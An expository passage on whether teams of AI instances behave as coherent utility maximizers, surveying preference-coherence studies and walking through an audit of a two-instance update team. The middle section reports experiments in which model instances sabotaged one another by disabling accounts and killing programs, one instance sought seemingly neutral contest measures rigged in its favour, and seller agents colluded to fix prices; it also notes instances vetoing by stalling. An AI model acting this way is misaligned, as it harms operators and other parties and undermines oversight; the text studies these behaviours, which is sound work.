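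Lee and colleagues choose log-probability because training a language model maximizes the log-probability of its training text. But training only adjusts the model's predictions to fit the text. A forecaster can score well by giving rain a 90% chance without wanting rain. The paper also draws on active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they aim to bring about. Under that theory, a prediction can express a goal, but the same distribution then has to represent both what the agent believes and what it wants.

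If we separate a part's probabilities from its preferences, the theorem about two outcomes no longer holds. Suppose two parts want opposite outcomes, and each gives the outcome it wants only a 10% chance. The pool gives each outcome 50%, so both parts count as better off. Each part does get what it wants more often if the distributions describe actions, but if they describe beliefs, the parts have only become more optimistic.

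A split that reproduces a network's output is no evidence that the network contains those parts, because many different splits give the same output. For example, an even chance of two outcomes is the equal-weight pool of an 80–20 part and a 20–80 part, and also of a 99–1 part and a 1–99 part. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in which every outcome is possible can be split into any number of different parts. Even if a part benefits from the pool, the smaller parts that make it up may not.

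The model predicts that if developers increase the weight of a benevolent persona without reducing the weight of other friendly personas, and keep the network's overall behaviour almost unchanged, the weight of some opposed persona will rise to cancel the change. This could explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a network to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. Lee and colleagues present this as a theoretical baseline, not a finding about any particular network. To test it, researchers would need to identify the personas by a method that doesn't assume the theory, then measure their weights before and after training.

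### Whether single models have coherent preferences

If a team makes incoherent choices, the cause may be incoherent preferences in the individual instances rather than the way the team combines those preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with 25% if a model chose at random.

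The study also tested expected utility directly, with lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

That is considerable coherence, but it doesn't extend to choices over time. GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, meaning its discount rate fell as the delay grew. If it discounts the same way from each new date, it can reverse its plans, as Nadia and Tom did.

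In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They had models compare all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if improving an outcome never made the model choose it less often. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

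| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, since a model can fail a comparison by changing one answer out of 20. A model could often fail this way and still rank most pairs of outcomes consistently, so the two studies are compatible.

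A model's answers may not guide what it does, even when they are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the text written after a direct appeal for effort 77% of the time, so the models could have done better.

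Models are also inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences, as assistants often must. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. Two instances working for the same user may therefore pursue different aims, even if both try to do what the user wants.

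### Whether teams act as a unit

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond the same way, the total keeps jumping back and forth across the target, so they need to take different roles.

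Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only under the third set. Riedl concludes that these groups worked as integrated units, but they didn't succeed significantly more often than the others.

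*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests for any claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts. But these tests measure coordination, which is different from maximizing expected utility. A well-coordinated team could still have cyclic preferences, and agents who work separately on unrelated tasks could together maximize one utility function.

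*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team, in which a lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and a program checked their proofs. This shows that a team can divide up a large task when every member has the same aim and a program can check the result. The agents didn't have to weigh one member's aims against another's or choose between risky options.

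Conflicting aims produce very different behaviour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same model were each assigned to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, at first without knowing about the others. Instances of every model tested sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts or killing competing programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle.

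In some of the Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner keep the software. The instance working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. Ngo worries about this kind of strategic behaviour when members bargain.

Some of these groups violated even the weakest requirement for acting on their members' preferences. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, the agents all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited system made 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 of them. By contrast, agents told to maximize their own profits as competing sellers soon fixed minimum prices together. They were then acting more like one seller, although nobody had designed them to.

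None of these studies tests whether a team's choices fit one probability function and one utility function, and no such test of a team of AI instances appears to have been published. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more broadly that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. For now, anyone who needs to know whether a particular team is coherent has to test it themselves.

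### An audit of a two-instance team

Suppose a company uses two instances of one model to manage software updates. It scores one, the release instance, on working updates and the other, the reliability instance, on avoiding outages. The two discuss each update and send one decision to a program that carries it out. Each cell below gives the release instance's score first and the reliability instance's score second.

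| | If the update works | If it is faulty | Expected, with a 25% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 and 0 | 0 and −30 | 7.5 and −7.5 |
| Limited trial | 5 and 0 | 0 and −5 | 3.75 and −1.25 |
| Wait | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The auditor first lists the parts and finds out what each one pursues. The list should include the program, since its settings may decide some cases. The company's instructions suggest that each instance will pursue its own score, but either might care about the total instead. To test this, the auditor lets the release instance decide alone on an update with a 25% chance of a fault. A trial has the higher total in this case, so if the instance releases the update, it is following its own score. Asking the instance about its aims is less reliable. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that three models stated with their choices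 in specific situations, and left Claude out of part of the analysis because its stated preferences were too neutral.

Next, the auditor compares the instances' beliefs. Suppose the release instance has seen only the latest test results and assigns a fault a 10% probability, while the reliability instance has seen only the record of past failures and assigns it 40%. After reading both documents, in either order, each instance assigns it 25%. Their disagreement came from different information, so adding up their weighted utilities can work for this decision.

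The auditor should also check whether the instances share information without help. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts known to all four supported the worse option, while facts known to only one agent supported the better one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. If the company's instances still give 10% and 40% after discussion, the company should give each instance both documents before trying anything more complicated.

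The third step is to find what determines the weights. The auditor can increase the loss from a faulty trial until the team would rather wait. With equal weights, the team should switch when the reliability instance would lose 15 points from a faulty trial, because its expected loss is then 3.75, equal to the release instance's expected gain. If the team switches at 5 points, it gives reliability three times as much weight as release. Yamin, Tang and colleagues use a similar idea for single models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask for a model's probabilities and its choices, then work out which losses would best explain the choices.

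Suppose the team gives both scores equal weight for updates but counts reliability three times as much when it buys servers, because only the reliability instance has the password for the server account. The team will then reject both of these changes:

| | Release instance | Reliability instance |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an update | −1.5 | +1.25 |
| Change to a server order | +2 | −1 |
| Both changes | +0.5 | +0.25 |

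Both instances would gain if the team accepted the two changes together. The company can fix this by setting one pair of weights for both kinds of decision and giving both instances the same access.

The auditor then looks at how the team settles disagreements. Suppose the program keeps its current setting if the discussion runs out of time. Either instance can then veto a change by stalling. The release instance gains by stalling if the current setting is "release now", and the reliability instance gains if it is "wait". The auditor can therefore test for vetoes by offering the same three options with different starting settings. A team that maximizes the total will always choose the trial, but a team with vetoes will keep whichever setting it started with.

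A team that tossed a coin between releasing and waiting, instead of running the trial, would violate strict Pareto. The release instance's expected utility would be 3.75, the same as from the trial, but the reliability instance's would be −3.75 instead of −1.25.

If the instances disagree about a probability even when they have the same documents, the auditor can also check how the team combines their estimates. Suppose one instance estimates 1% and the other 50%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives about 26% and geometric pooling about 9%, so the auditor should be able to tell from the team's choices which method is closer. If the team settles the disagreement by a bet, its later choices should favor the preferences of the instance whose forecast turns out better.

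The fifth step is to repeat the questions after new evidence. Before a further test of the update, the auditor asks the team what it will do if the update passes. Suppose all working updates and half of the faulty ones pass this test. A pass would lower the chance of a fault from 25% to 14%. Releasing would then have a total of 4.3 and the trial 3.6, so the team should plan to release if the update passes.

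Suppose the update passes, but the team chooses the trial. The auditor finds that only the release instance received the result. Its estimate is now 14%, the reliability instance's is still 25%, and the team has averaged the two to get about 20%, which makes the trial the better choice. The auditor repeats the exercise and gives both instances the result. If the team then keeps to its plan, the company only needs to fix how it shares new information with the instances. If the team still departs from its plan, the auditor should check whether its weights have changed or whether its way of combining beliefs violates Bayes' rule.

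Finally, the auditor offers choices that would expose a reversal. One is a common-ratio test, like those experimenters gave to groups. The auditor tells the team, truthfully, that the company has a one in five chance of carrying out the team's decision and will otherwise wait. This shouldn't change what the team decides. Another test is to improve the option the team chose, for example by making a faulty trial less damaging, and check that the team still chooses it. The auditor should also offer every pair of options separately, to look for cycles.

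The auditor should repeat each choice several times with the options in different orders, because a single changed answer may be random. The auditor should also give the same choices to one instance that has all the documents and is told to maximize the total score. If that instance reverses its choices as often as the team does, changing how the team makes decisions is unlikely to help much, and the company may do better with a more consistent model or more time for reasoning.
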